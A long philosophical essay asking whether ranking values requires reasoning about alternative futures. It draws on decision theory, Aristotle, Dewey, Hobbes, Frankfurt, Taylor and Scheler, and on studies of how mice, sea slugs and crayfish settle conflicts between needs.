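# Whether ranking values requires reasoning about alternative futures

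## What a ranking of values is and what is claimed about it

A ranking of values orders the things a person or animal cares about by which takes precedence when it is impossible to have both. People rank honesty against kindness, or income against free time, and an animal short of both food and water has to seek one of them first. Psychologists who study human values treat this ordering as part of what values are. Schwartz (2022), whose theory identifies ten basic values, holds that each person's values form an ordered system of priorities and that the trade-off among competing values guides attitudes and behaviour. Schwartz also holds that people rarely think about their values when making everyday decisions, but become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another.

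Some philosophers hold that a creature can rank its values only if it can imagine different courses of action and compare their consequences. Their opponents point to animals and machines that settle conflicts between needs without foresight. The two sides disagree partly about how minds work, and partly because philosophers, economists and neuroscientists use words such as "hierarchy", "preference" and "value" in different senses.

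For example, a hungry and thirsty rat stands at a fork in a maze, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. It can take only one arm at a time. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) traces this puzzle to Aristotle, who asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass.

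### Two kinds of hierarchy

"Hierarchy of values" can mean a priority ranking, which determines which of two values takes precedence when they conflict. The rat has one if it puts water before food. The phrase can also mean a means-end hierarchy, in which an agent values some things because they lead to others. The rat values the right arm because it leads to water, and water because it relieves thirst. The values in this chain don't conflict with each other, and a rat could have a full set of such chains for food and another for water without ranking either above the other.

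*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) gives an example of a layered account. Basic values are at the bottom, and are experiences that are innately good or bad, such as eating, pain or social esteem. Contextual values come next, and acquire their worth by predicting basic values in a particular setting. For instance, animals will work for a token that experimenters have paired with food, even when the work itself never brings food. Ultimate values are at the top, and are abstract goals or rules that promote the lower values across many settings. Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing among conquest, philosophy and a life of luxury. On this theory, the brain infers which ultimate value is most probable given that reward follows, and in the worked example the probabilities are 0.7 for conquest, 0.2 for luxury and 0.1 for philosophy. Conquest then guides Alexander everywhere,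 even at the palace, where drinking is more likely to bring reward (0.6) than rallying the nobles to war (0.4). He chose conquest as a means to admiration and other basic rewards, but now pursues it for its own sake.

The figures are invented, and the theory is a proposal about how brains might work. It is useful here because it contains both kinds of hierarchy, with means-end links between the layers and a contest for priority among conquest, philosophy and luxury. An argument that means-end hierarchies depend on beliefs about consequences would not settle whether priority rankings do too.

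### Values, preferences, goals and drives

A value, broadly, is anything that counts for an agent in favour of an action or an outcome. Research on reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward which actions to take, has made the term more specific. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz distinguishes the expected value of an action as a means from the intrinsic reward of an outcome, and argues that neither is all there is to value. When a rat turns right to get a drink, turning right has instrumental value and drinking has intrinsic value.

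A preference places one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, unlike a desire for a single thing. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. An observer assigns this kind of "as-if" preference because it fits behaviour, without claiming anything about what happens inside. If a rat chooses water over food on nine mornings out of ten, an observer can assign it an as-if preference for water, but this does not show that the rat has an internal state that places water above food.

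Spurrett (2018) argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that many animals, including some insects, have preferences. On this account, preferences represent the expected values of actions or situations and help an animal use its limited time and energy well. They need not be conscious, play a part in deliberation or represent a goal. Anyone who accepts this modest standard as enough for ranking values has gone some way towards rejecting the claim that ranking them requires foresight.

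A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give the two criteria that experimenters use for goal-directed action: the action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the agent must want that result when choosing. A drive, such as hunger, is an internal push towards one kind of behaviour and need not represent any outcome. Psychologists have used the word "drive" for several theoretical constructs, and Spurrett notes that they have since given up most of these in favour of ideas based on reward.

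### Completeness, transitivity and utility

Suppose the rat has a third option, resting in its nest. Its preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if they carry over from pair to pair, so that if it likes water at least as much as food, and food at least as much as rest, it also likes water at least as much as rest.

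Either condition can fail. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a young man who must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. He may think about it for a long time and still neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good, which leaves a gap in his ranking. Transitivity fails when preferences run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer. This "money pump" works only if she keeps paying regardless of what she has already paid. It is a reason to think circular preferences are costly, but people may still have them.

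A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, a theorem in the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. One such function gives each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the rat ranks water over food and food over rest, water gets 3, food 2 and rest 1. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters. No numbers can represent circular preferences, because u(water) would have to be greater than u(food), u(food) greater than u(rest), and u(rest) greater than u(water).

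When there are infinitely many options, a ranking with fixed priorities can be definite and still have no utility function. Suppose a rat prefers any extra water, however little, to any amount of food, so that food only breaks ties. This is a lexicographic preference, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents it. When quantities vary continuously, each amount of water would need its own interval of numbers to represent the differences in food, and the number line cannot contain that many separate intervals.

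An observer can sometimes recover an ordering from choices alone. If the observer knows what the rat would choose from every set of options, two conditions guarantee that its choices fit a complete and transitive ordering. First, if the rat takes water when all three options are on offer, it must still take water when the nest is closed. Second, if it would accept either of two options from a small set, adding more options must not leave only one of them acceptable.

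Representation theorems extend this kind of result to uncertain outcomes. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They proved that if the preferences obey certain axioms, completeness and transitivity among them, then there are utilities such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher:

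EU(lottery) = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Let water have utility 1 and rest utility 0. If the rat is indifferent between food for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of water and a 40% chance of rest, then food has utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the rat's preferences over gambles determine the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Leonard Savage published a theorem in 1954 that derives the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from the agent's preferences.

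None of this shows what goes on inside the rat. As Thoma explains, the theorems prove that an agent who obeys the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, which leaves open other ways of representing the same agent. Meacham and Weisberg make the point in *Rejecting Representationalism* with a bank machine, which one can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes taking on the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while keeping his own preferences. The theorem would still give him his old probabilities and utilities, which would no longer describe his mind. Many decision theorists accept the point. Easwaran writes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that, on the standard interpretations, the utilities are not fundamentally real. Realists take utility to measure something like strength of desire, but they need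 evidence or argument beyond the theorem to show that an agent's utilities in that sense match the ones the theorem supplies.

Real animals also choose less neatly than a simple ordering would suggest. Richman and colleagues gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of free choices between a food spout and a water spout. The mice stayed with one reward for long runs and then switched suddenly. If one need had strict priority, a mouse would have satisfied it fully before turning to the other, and if the larger need always won, the mouse would have alternated regularly. The choices were not random either. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time, and that last choice predicted the next one better than the sizes of the needs did.

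An observer who wants to assign such a mouse an as-if preference must either call it nearly indifferent or describe the options more finely, as "water during a run of drinking" and "water during a run of eating". Thoma warns that with fine enough descriptions, any circle of preferences disappears and the axioms no longer exclude anything. For this reason, philosophers have proposed limits on redescription. Philip Pettit proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about.

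### The argument for foresight

The claim that ranking values takes foresight can be put as an argument in five steps:

1. To rank two values is to settle which wins when they conflict.
2. Values conflict when different courses of action would serve them.
3. Settling the conflict means comparing those courses of action.
4. An agent can compare courses it has not yet taken only by representing what would follow from each.
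5. So ranking values requires comparing alternative futures, that is, incompatible courses of events that the agent represents together as possible.

The wording draws on ideas about deliberation from Aristotle and the American pragmatist John Dewey, but neither of them put the claim in this form.

The argument looks strongest for a decision such as whether to leave a secure job for a more interesting one, which is hard to see anyone settling without some thought about how each life would go. Its weak point is that "settling" a conflict has two meanings. It can mean having a standing order, such as a triage rule that fixes in advance which patients a doctor sees first, or it can mean making up one's mind when the conflict arises. The opening premise is plausible in either sense, but the claim that settling involves comparison needs the second. The conclusion does not follow if a creature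 can have a standing order without ever making a comparison.

Step 4 can be doubted for a different reason. The rat has not yet turned right today, but it may have done so many times before, and a record of how well those turns went could be enough to compare the two arms. A defender of the argument can answer that comparing such records is not yet ranking values, because the rat is comparing arms of a maze and does not represent food or water as such. But then the claim depends on what counts as "ranking", and the defender needs a reason for defining it that way that does not assume foresight is necessary.

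### Four ways to settle a conflict

The rat's nervous system might have a built-in priority, so that thirst shuts down feeding. Spurrett describes a sea slug that eats almost anything and would eat its own eggs if laying them did not release a hormone that suppresses eating. The hormone protects the eggs even though the slug does not represent them as bad food. Such priorities require little processing, but a strict one wastes opportunities, since an animal that always puts water first will pass up a large meal for a few drops.

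Built-in priorities can also shift with the state of the body. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that male mice turned from company to food as they grew hungrier, and that well-fed mice did the same when experimenters activated neurons that drive hunger. A change in internal state was enough to reorder the two activities. The result does not rule out that the mice also anticipated the meal.

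Alternatively, the rat may rely on stored values, which are numbers or strengths that past rewards have attached to each arm. It would then take the arm with the higher value, without predicting anything. This method is quick, but it depends on past results. *Models of morality* gives the example of pushing, which has usually turned out well with doors and badly with people. Someone guided only by stored values will go wrong whenever an action doesn't have its usual result. If either built-in priority or stored value is enough for a ranking, the five-step argument fails.

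In model-based evaluation, the rat works forwards from its possible actions to their outcomes. It uses a world model, which is information about what state will follow from each action in each state, to work out that right leads to water and left to food. It then values those outcomes by its present needs. Dolan and Dayan describe this as a search through a tree of possible actions and results, which becomes very demanding as the branches multiply. When needs change, this method can lead to different choices from stored values. For example, a rat may have learned the maze only while hungry, and found the water without ever wanting it. On the first day it is thirsty and well fed, its stored values still favour the left arm, but a rat that predicts outcomes can turn right at once.

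Predicting outcomes is not enough to rank them, however. A rat that foresees food on one side and water on the other still needs something that makes the water count for more. If that something is itself a ranking of food and water, then comparing futures depends on a ranking that was already there.

People can also ask which of their values should take priority. Rigoli cites the story that Alexander, after meeting the penniless philosopher Diogenes, said "were I not Alexander, I would be Diogenes". Rigoli takes this as a sign that a person can weigh rival ultimate values and settle on one. Such reflection can change the ranking itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists revising one of the conflicting preferences as a common way to resolve a conflict. It also mentions reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts preferences about different aspects of an issue until they fit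 together.

Reflection does not always change what a person does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a dieter who prefers eating a treat to going without, but also prefers not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg doubt that this captures weakness of will. On Jeffrey's account, the dieter does nothing wrong in eating the treat, because he cannot change the craving on the spot. But most people, including the dieter, would say that he gave in to temptation against his own interest.

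## Arguments that ranking values requires deliberation

Most philosophers who connect ranking values with foresight do so through deliberation, which means comparing several courses of action before choosing one. The idea that a conflict of values calls for deliberation goes back at least to a short passage in Aristotle, where he also describes what animals can do without it.

### Aristotle's single standard

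Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguishes two forms of imagination. All animals have sensitive imagination, which works with images left over from perception. Only those that can calculate have deliberative imagination, since "whether this or that shall be enacted is already a task requiring calculation". A deliberator pursues whatever is greater, so it also needs a single standard to measure by. Aristotle concludes that it must be able to combine several images into one.

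Suppose a woman has a free evening and could either visit a lonely friend or finish some paid work. On Aristotle's account, she has to measure both options by the same standard, perhaps how much good each would do, and choose the one that ranks higher.

Aristotle's remark about images is obscure, and Cagnoli Fiecconi's *Aristotle's Peculiarly Human Psychology* describes two readings of it. On the first, the images show different means to an end, and the deliberator makes one out of them by picking the best. On the second, which goes back to the ancient commentator Philoponus, the deliberator builds a detailed picture from simpler ones. For example, someone who has decided to walk to a friend's house might combine images of herself travelling, going on foot and moving over land. The woman decides how to spend her evening by comparing images of it on the first reading, but on the second she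 may decide before the full picture forms and use it only to carry out her decision.

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Deliberation can involve choosing among alternatives, which fits the claim that ranking values requires reasoning about alternative futures, but here the alternatives are different means to one end. Taken literally, his account describes how someone works out which means serve which ends, but not how she came to rank friendship against money. Some scholars, including David Wiggins, read "means" broadly enough to include working out what an end such as living well consists in. On that reading, deliberation could also rank values.

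If the woman's single standard already fixes how much friendship counts against money, she has her ranking before she calculates, and the calculation only applies it to this evening. The foresight claim is easier to defend if the standard is vague, such as "a good life", and she learns how much friendship and money contribute to it only by thinking through particular cases. She also probably does not need a common measure, since a person who always puts friends before money can choose between two evenings without comparing them on a single scale.

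On this theory, animals that cannot calculate can still feel, desire and picture things that have not happened yet, but they cannot measure one imagined outcome against another. Aristotle thinks they must have desires because they feel pleasure and pain, and he suggests that even animals whose only sense is touch have desire and imagination in an indefinite form. Shields, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination*, describes Aristotelian imagination as a faculty of humans and most other animals that stores and recalls images, including images that guide action. Cagnoli Fiecconi thinks a thirsty animal may picture the way to the nearest pool even when nothing around it prompts the thought.

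But Aristotle also allows conflicts between desires to end without measurement. In discussing human weakness of will, he says that appetite contains no deliberative element, yet it can overpower a person's considered wish, and one appetite can overpower another in the same way. If thirst can overpower hunger in a person who isn't deliberating, it is hard to see why it couldn't do so in a rat. A defender may object that overpowering is not ranking. That is right about a single episode, but less clearly right about a rat in which thirst regularly wins, since such a rat has a stable order of priority.

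### Dewey's rehearsal in imagination

John Dewey described deliberation as a comparison of imagined futures. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he calls it "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action". It starts when a habit and a new impulse block each other. The person then imagines what would happen if they acted on each in turn, and can take back an act tried only in thought. Dewey compares the process to planning a voyage. The planner keeps deliberating while picturing rocks and gales, and sets out after picturing open sea and a fair wind.

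Dewey doesn't rely on Aristotle's common measure. He writes in the next chapter that deliberation's job is to "resolve entanglements in existing activity" and recover harmony, and he rejects the utilitarian view that it adds up profit and loss. What people imagine can also change what they want. The woman with the free evening might picture herself doing her paperwork at her friend's kitchen table, and find that this satisfies both wishes in an altered form. If rehearsal reshapes desires in this way, she may have no finished ranking to consult beforehand. This supports the foresight claim better than Aristotle's calculation does, because the comparison helps produce the ranking instead of applying one.

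Dewey, however, calls it a great error to suppose that people have no preferences until they choose. He says that an excess of preferences prompts deliberation, and that choice is the emergence of a unified preference out of competing ones. A defender of the view that ranking requires deliberation can reasonably reply that competing preferences are not yet a ranking. The woman wants both company and money, and neither comes first until she has a unified preference.

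Other parts of Dewey's account give the defender less support. He describes choices in which one object so dominates the imagination that the person is carried away without considering alternatives. He mentions Oliver Cromwell, who worked himself into fits of anger when he wanted to do things his conscience would not justify. Dewey counts these as choices, though unreasonable ones. So on his view a conflict can end without any comparison, but comparing is part of ending it well. He also says that the competing tendencies support one another "temporarily at least", and that deliberation is a search for a way to act. Deliberation can therefore succeed tonight without settling how the woman will rank friendship and money next week.

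In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey separates prizing a thing, or holding it dear, from appraising it, or judging it in relation to other things. He retells Charles Lamb's comic story of the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners taste the meat. From then on, whenever they want pork, they build a house, pen pigs in it and burn it down. The owners are foolish to pursue pork without considering the houses they destroy, not to like it. Dewey concludes that nobody can say how much an end is worth apart from the means of reaching it, and people learn about means by thinking ahead.

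On the opposite reading of the story, burning down a house for dinner looks absurd because most people already care more about houses than about pork, and foresight only reveals that the two conflict. Whether Dewey is right depends on how a villager who has never considered the trade would respond to it, and this surely varies from case to case. If he would refuse as soon as someone described the trade, it seems natural to say that he ranked his house higher all along. If he would have to think about it, and might decide either way depending on what he imagined, Dewey's description fits him better.

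### Hobbes's deliberating beasts

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), defines deliberation as the whole series of desires, aversions, hopes and fears that someone has about a possible action, from the time the question comes up until the person does the thing or thinks it impossible. Deliberation in this sense involves no calculation. Hobbes calls the last appetite or aversion right before the action the will. He sees the same succession in other living creatures and concludes that "beasts also deliberate". He rejects the medieval definition of will as rational appetite because, under that definition, no one could voluntarily act against reason.

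A dog on a riverbank might see a stick float past, want it, shrink from the cold water, want the stick again and jump. By Hobbes's definition, the dog has deliberated and willed, even though it never weighed the stick against the cold to judge which mattered more. If some conflicts end this way, then settling a conflict does not always involve comparing courses of action.

Hobbes gives less support than this suggests to the view that ranking values doesn't require foresight. He says that the appetites and aversions in deliberation "are raised by foresight of the good and evil consequences", and that whoever can see furthest along the chain of consequences deliberates best. He even holds that walking and speaking depend on a prior thought of where, which way and what. The dog may therefore need to imagine catching the stick and feeling the cold, one after the other, but Hobbes doesn't require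 it to represent both futures together. That is enough to reject the conclusion that ranking requires comparing alternative futures, but only if the dog is ranking.

There is good reason to doubt that acting on the last appetite amounts to ranking. If the dog acts on whichever appetite comes last, it might jump on Monday and turn away on Tuesday while caring about sticks and warmth exactly as much on both days, so the order in which its appetites arrive doesn't show which matters more to it. To credit the dog with a ranking, Hobbes would need to add that something lasting in the dog, such as the greater strength of one appetite, makes the series end the same way in similar conditions. This wouldn't require the dog to compare its appetites, since a stronger appetite can outlast a weaker one without the dog noticing that it is stronger.

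### Futures that people have not lived

Alasdair MacIntyre makes the link with the future explicit in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). In *I Am My Animal Body*, a review of the book, Latar writes that MacIntyre thinks human beings can use language to reflect on their reasons for acting, stand back from immediate desires, and imagine alternative possible futures, and that they need these abilities to become what he calls independent practical reasoners. MacIntyre includes the future because different futures offer a person different sets of goods, so someone who can picture only one way her life might go has little to reason about.

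Aristotle's and Dewey's examples tend to hide conflicts between values that aren't felt at the same time. A hungry and thirsty rat feels both needs at once. But Latar describes a child who wants to eat chocolate every time she sees it and has to learn to give it up for her health. When she sees the chocolate, she feels no competing desire for health. The conflict is spread over years, so somebody has to think ahead to notice it. For values such as health, a career or a lasting marriage, foresight may therefore be necessary before there is any conflict to settle.

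However, a child's ranking of values can rest on her parents' foresight instead of her own. They can teach her to put health before sweets long before she can picture herself at fifty. MacIntyre himself insists that people learn practical reasoning from others and never stop depending on them.

MacIntyre accepts that creatures without such foresight can have reasons for what they do. He concludes that dolphins have beliefs and reasons because they hunt together, play and direct their actions towards ends that are good for them. People also have such reasons before they have language, and he argues that reflecting on one's reasons presupposes already having some. One could similarly argue that a person can reflect on the order of her values only if at least a rough order already guides her. MacIntyre's claim about imagined futures therefore concerns what independent reasoning requires, and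 it doesn't show that a dolphin cannot put a calf's safety before a meal.

In contrast, L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices lead to futures people cannot imagine in the way that seems to matter. Her examples are becoming a vampire and having a first child. She calls such experiences epistemically transformative, because nobody can know what they are like without having them, and personally transformative, because they change what the person cares about. A woman deciding whether to have a child is supposed to imagine each life, ask how much she would value it and choose the better one. Paul objects that she has no way to tell how much she would value life as a parent.

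Yet many people in that position rank family above freedom, or the reverse, with complete confidence. If comparing futures means imagining what they would be like from the inside, these people must have formed their rankings some other way. Their rankings may not be sensible, and Paul questions whether the choice can be rational, not whether people can have a preference about it. But the existence of these rankings counts against any version of the foresight claim that relies on vivid imagination.

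Those who think ranking values requires comparing futures can allow that a person may compare two futures without knowing what one of them is like. A prospective parent knows about the broken nights and the cost, and she can ask other parents whether they are glad they had children. Elizabeth Harman has argued that this kind of testimony can be enough to know which choice would be better. Richard Pettigrew has proposed treating one's future values as uncertain, like other unknown facts. Suppose a man thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to him and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is higher than the value of childlessness if he puts that at 4.

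Paul thinks that choosing in this way means treating one's own life like a stranger's. If the man now cares mostly about his work and would care mostly about his child afterwards, he also has to decide whether to use his present values or the ones he would acquire. Better information about either future would not settle that. Paul suggests he ask whether he wants to discover what such a life is like and who he would become. He can rank discovery above staying as he is without specifying what he would discover, but he still has two possible futures in mind, if only in outline.

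### Preference as a total evaluation

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman offers another argument for a demanding view of ranking, based on the definition of preference. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) counts four main concepts that English speakers call preference, including enjoying or choosing one thing over another. He argues that economists, whatever some of them say, take preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations, which cover everything that bears on the choice apart from the person's beliefs and the limits on what is possible. If Jill ranks two restaurants only by how much her uncle would enjoy them, her evaluation is partial. It becomes total when she also counts her own enjoyment, the price and anything else that matters to her.

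On this definition, a preference can seem to result from a great deal of thought. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop will drip on his good suit. To have complete and consistent preferences, he would need to rank whole states of the world in which all such details are fixed. Hausman says the only plausible way anyone could form such a ranking, or something close to it, is by weighing many competing considerations. He allows that someone with remarkably well-tuned gut feelings could in principle form one without doing so.

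Erik Angner objects to this view in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018). He denies that preferences in economics are judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. He also denies that economics needs an explicit definition of preference. He reads Hausman as committing economists to a theory that people form preferences by working through their partial evaluations, and he thinks cognitive science has refuted that theory.

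Hausman's answer weakens any attempt to use his definition as evidence for the foresight claim. He says that nobody can carry out a complete evaluation of this kind, so complete preferences are an idealisation that works tolerably well when the options are few and familiar. He also explains that "total" contrasts with "partial", so a ranking can be total however it was formed. Jill's ranking might be the result of careful thought, or parts of it might rest on a whim.

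Hausman holds that people's preferences among actions depend on their beliefs about the consequences and on their preferences among those consequences. For example, a voter's choice of candidate is hard to understand without knowing what she expects each candidate to do in office. This supports the premise that comparing untaken actions requires representing their consequences. But economists usually treat preferences among consequences as given, so this account of choice doesn't show that people needed foresight to form those preferences.

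### Scheler on felt rank

The German philosopher Max Scheler rejected any link between ranking values and action. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–16), he argues that people grasp which of two values is higher in an act of feeling that he calls preferring. This differs from choosing, which is always between actions, because a person can prefer roses to carnations without thinking of buying, growing or picking either. Scheler arranges values in four levels. The agreeable and the disagreeable are lowest, followed by vital values such as health and nobility, then spiritual values such as beauty, justice and knowledge, and finally the holy. He believes that this order never changes, although the actual preferences of people and societies do.

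If Scheler is right, the five-step argument starts from the false premise that ranking two values means deciding what to do when they conflict. He thinks the rank comes first and explains how we should resolve the conflict. Someone listening to a late Beethoven quartet may feel that it is worth more than a good lunch without having to choose between them.

A defender can ask what such a feeling amounts to if it never affects what the person would do. A man who sincerely feels that music stands above food, but who would give up any amount of music for a slightly better lunch, does not obviously rank music higher. Scheler would answer that people often fail to act on what they see to be better. That is true, but if action is no test, he needs another way to tell a correct feeling of rank from a mistaken one. He offers several marks of a higher value, including that it endures, that many people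 can share it without dividing it, and that it brings deeper contentment. Judging whether a value has these marks seems to require some thought about what living by it would be like, which is part of what he wanted to exclude. He could accept such thought as a way of checking a ranking and still deny that rankings come from it.

Scheler's evidence is a careful description of experience, and readers whose experience differs have no particular reason to accept his four levels. But the distinction between preferring and choosing doesn't depend on those levels. People rank things they will never have to choose between, such as composers or historical figures. Scheler also concedes to his opponents that, although a person can feel that an act is preferable without representing any of the alternatives, some awareness that she could prefer something else must accompany the feeling. That awareness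 involves much less than comparing two imagined futures, but arguably more than a drive does.

### Having a ranking and endorsing one

Some philosophers would say that a rat whose thirst reliably overrides its hunger lacks something more important than foresight, because it has no view about which desire it should act on. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which course notes from Pomona College quote and explain, develops this idea. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and it becomes a second-order volition when the person wants that first-order desire to move her to act. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

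Frankfurt calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. His examples include all non-human animals, young children and some adults. He compares two drug addicts whose cravings are equally strong. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

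Frankfurt's wanton is a poor example of a creature that can't think ahead, because he says that nothing prevents a wanton from reasoning about how to get what it wants. He also remarks that some other species appear to deliberate. *Persons, Agents and Wantons* (2024) even defends the view that any competent group agent must be a wanton. So a creature could compare detailed futures and still have no second-order volitions. The reverse also seems possible, since the unwilling addict hates his present craving and need not picture two alternative lives to do so.

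The unwilling addict's "ranking" can mean the order of what moves him, which puts the drug first, or the order of what he wants to move him, which puts it last. A wanton has only the first kind of ordering. Whether that counts as a ranking of values depends on whether the term refers to what takes priority in the creature or to what the creature endorses. As the five-step argument states it, the foresight claim is about which value wins in a conflict, and wantons can fit that description.

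A supporter of the reflective view may reply that an ordering counts as the agent's values only if the agent endorses it. But it is not clear why a desire should gain this authority by being about another desire. The Pomona College notes question both stopping at second-order desires, since a person could have desires about those too, and the assumption that second-order desires are always what people really want. Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* suggests that this assumption is false. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and is ashamed of the sympathy that stops him. Many readers, including the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, think the sympathy reveals better values than the conscience he wishes he could obey.

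Charles Taylor has a different account of what reflection adds. It centres on strong evaluation, a concept he developed in essays such as "Responsibility for Self" (1976) and which Meijer (2018) examines in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. In weak evaluation, a person weighs desires simply as things she wants. If she is hungry but would also like a swim, she may put off lunch so that she can do both. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves as noble or base, brave or cowardly, and asks what kind of person she would be if she acted on them. Taylor calls someone who only evaluates weakly a "simple weigher", and thinks such a person lacks depth and cannot put into words why one option is better.

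The two sorts of evaluation involve different sorts of conflict. Lunch and the swim conflict because of the timetable, and a longer lunch hour would end the conflict. Courage and cowardice are opposed whatever the timetable, since part of seeing one act as courageous is seeing the alternative as cowardly. The premise that values conflict when different courses of action would serve them fits the swim well. It fits Taylor's more serious cases less well, because the person already describes her options as opposed before she works out what would follow from each.

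A simple weigher can still put lunch before swimming every day. Taylor denies that this ordering expresses who she is, and he doubts that a recognisably human life could consist of nothing else, but neither point implies that she has no ordering. In *Caretakers of value*, Woodward (2024) defends a difference in kind between humans and other animals, yet he describes a mammalian mind, closer to a chimpanzee's than a vole's, that can consider rival plans of action and weigh them. He thinks self-consciousness is what sets humans apart, and he quotes Christine Korsgaard's remark that people do not merely have intentions but "assess and adopt them". If Woodward is right, some animals weigh alternatives but lack what the reflective view demands. Experiments on apes and on people with amnesia bear on what such animals can foresee, but they could not settle whether an unendorsed ordering counts as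 a ranking of values.

Taylor's argument is strongest for values that, unlike thirst and hunger, depend on language. Nobody can rank honour above comfort without some idea of honour, and Taylor holds that the words people use for such things help to create the distinctions they mark. A creature without those words may have no such values to rank.

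## Ranking without foresight by fixed priorities and stored values

Hunger, thirst and fear do not depend on words, and some animals with very simple nervous systems settle conflicts among them. These animals are the best counterexamples to the argument for foresight. Step 3 of that argument requires comparing courses of action, but an animal with a built-in order of priority may never do so. Step 4 requires representing what would follow from each course, but an animal that relies on stored values may compare courses without doing this.

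### A sea slug's order of priority

The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea californica* is a carnivore that eats members of its own species but spares its own eggs. In the early 1970s, physiologists tested which of its behaviours took priority by provoking two at once. A slug on its back normally turns itself over, but when the experimenters offered it squid extract, it stayed upside down and fed. Feeding also took precedence over mating, resting and pulling back the head. Neither the time of day nor electric shocks to the sensory veil at the front of the head changed the amount of extract needed to start feeding. Only a full stomach or heavy mechanical stimulation increased that amount.

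In a later study of 32 slugs, neither feeding nor withdrawal had absolute priority over the other. When physiologists varied the strength of both food and touch, each behaviour weakened the other. The earlier finding, that activity in the feeding system suppresses other behaviours, had looked like a priority ranking with no comparison behind it.

Hunger also changes the outcome. In *Cost-benefit analysis potential in feeding behavior of a predatory snail*, Gillette, Huang and colleagues (2000) found that the fuller a slug was, the more concentrated a food stimulus had to be before the slug would bite, but the concentration that made it turn away stayed low and roughly constant. So a full slug avoids food, while a partly full one avoids faint traces of food and attacks stronger ones. The hungriest slugs will even attack mildly acidic seawater, which normally repels them. Gillette and colleagues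 describe this as a simple cost-benefit computation that weighs the need for nutrients against the energy an attack takes and the risk of meeting another predator.

*A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision* (Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues, 2012) describes a circuit that lets a slug choose between approach and avoidance without picturing a meal and an injury and comparing them. The slug's nervous system retains its state of appetite even after researchers remove it from the body. The nerves that drive feeding fire more often if the slug was hungry. Stimulating a sensory nerve on one side produces the signals for a turn, towards the stimulus if the slug was hungry and away from it if well fed. In one preparation, activity in a single feeding neuron switched the signals from avoidance to approach, and silencing the neuron switched them back.

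Hirayama and colleagues conclude that the slug turns away from things by default, and that enough excitation in its feeding network reverses the turn. Hunger, the present taste or smell, and past experience raise or lower that excitation. The proposed mechanism for the reversal is still a hypothesis, but *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* reports that a virtual slug built on these relations makes realistic foraging choices. None of these relations requires the slug to represent what will happen after it turns.

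A defender of the foresight argument could say that the slug does compare its options, because signals for and against feeding meet in one network and the stronger signals determine what it does. A pair of scales compares two weights in the same sense. If step 3 requires only this kind of comparison, step 4 is false, because scales do not represent the future. If step 3 requires more, it is false, because the slug settles the conflict without anything more.

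The crayfish is an even simpler case. Herberholz and Marquart (2012), in *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*, describe two pairs of giant nerve fibres that run the length of the animal. A single impulse in one of these fibres can trigger a tail-flip that throws the crayfish away from an attacker. The tail-flip starts within 5 to 15 milliseconds of a touch near the tail. In one experiment, young crayfish used tail-flips to evade about half of the strikes by dragonfly nymphs. Once a strike excites one of these fibres enough, the crayfish tail-flips regardless of what else it was doing.

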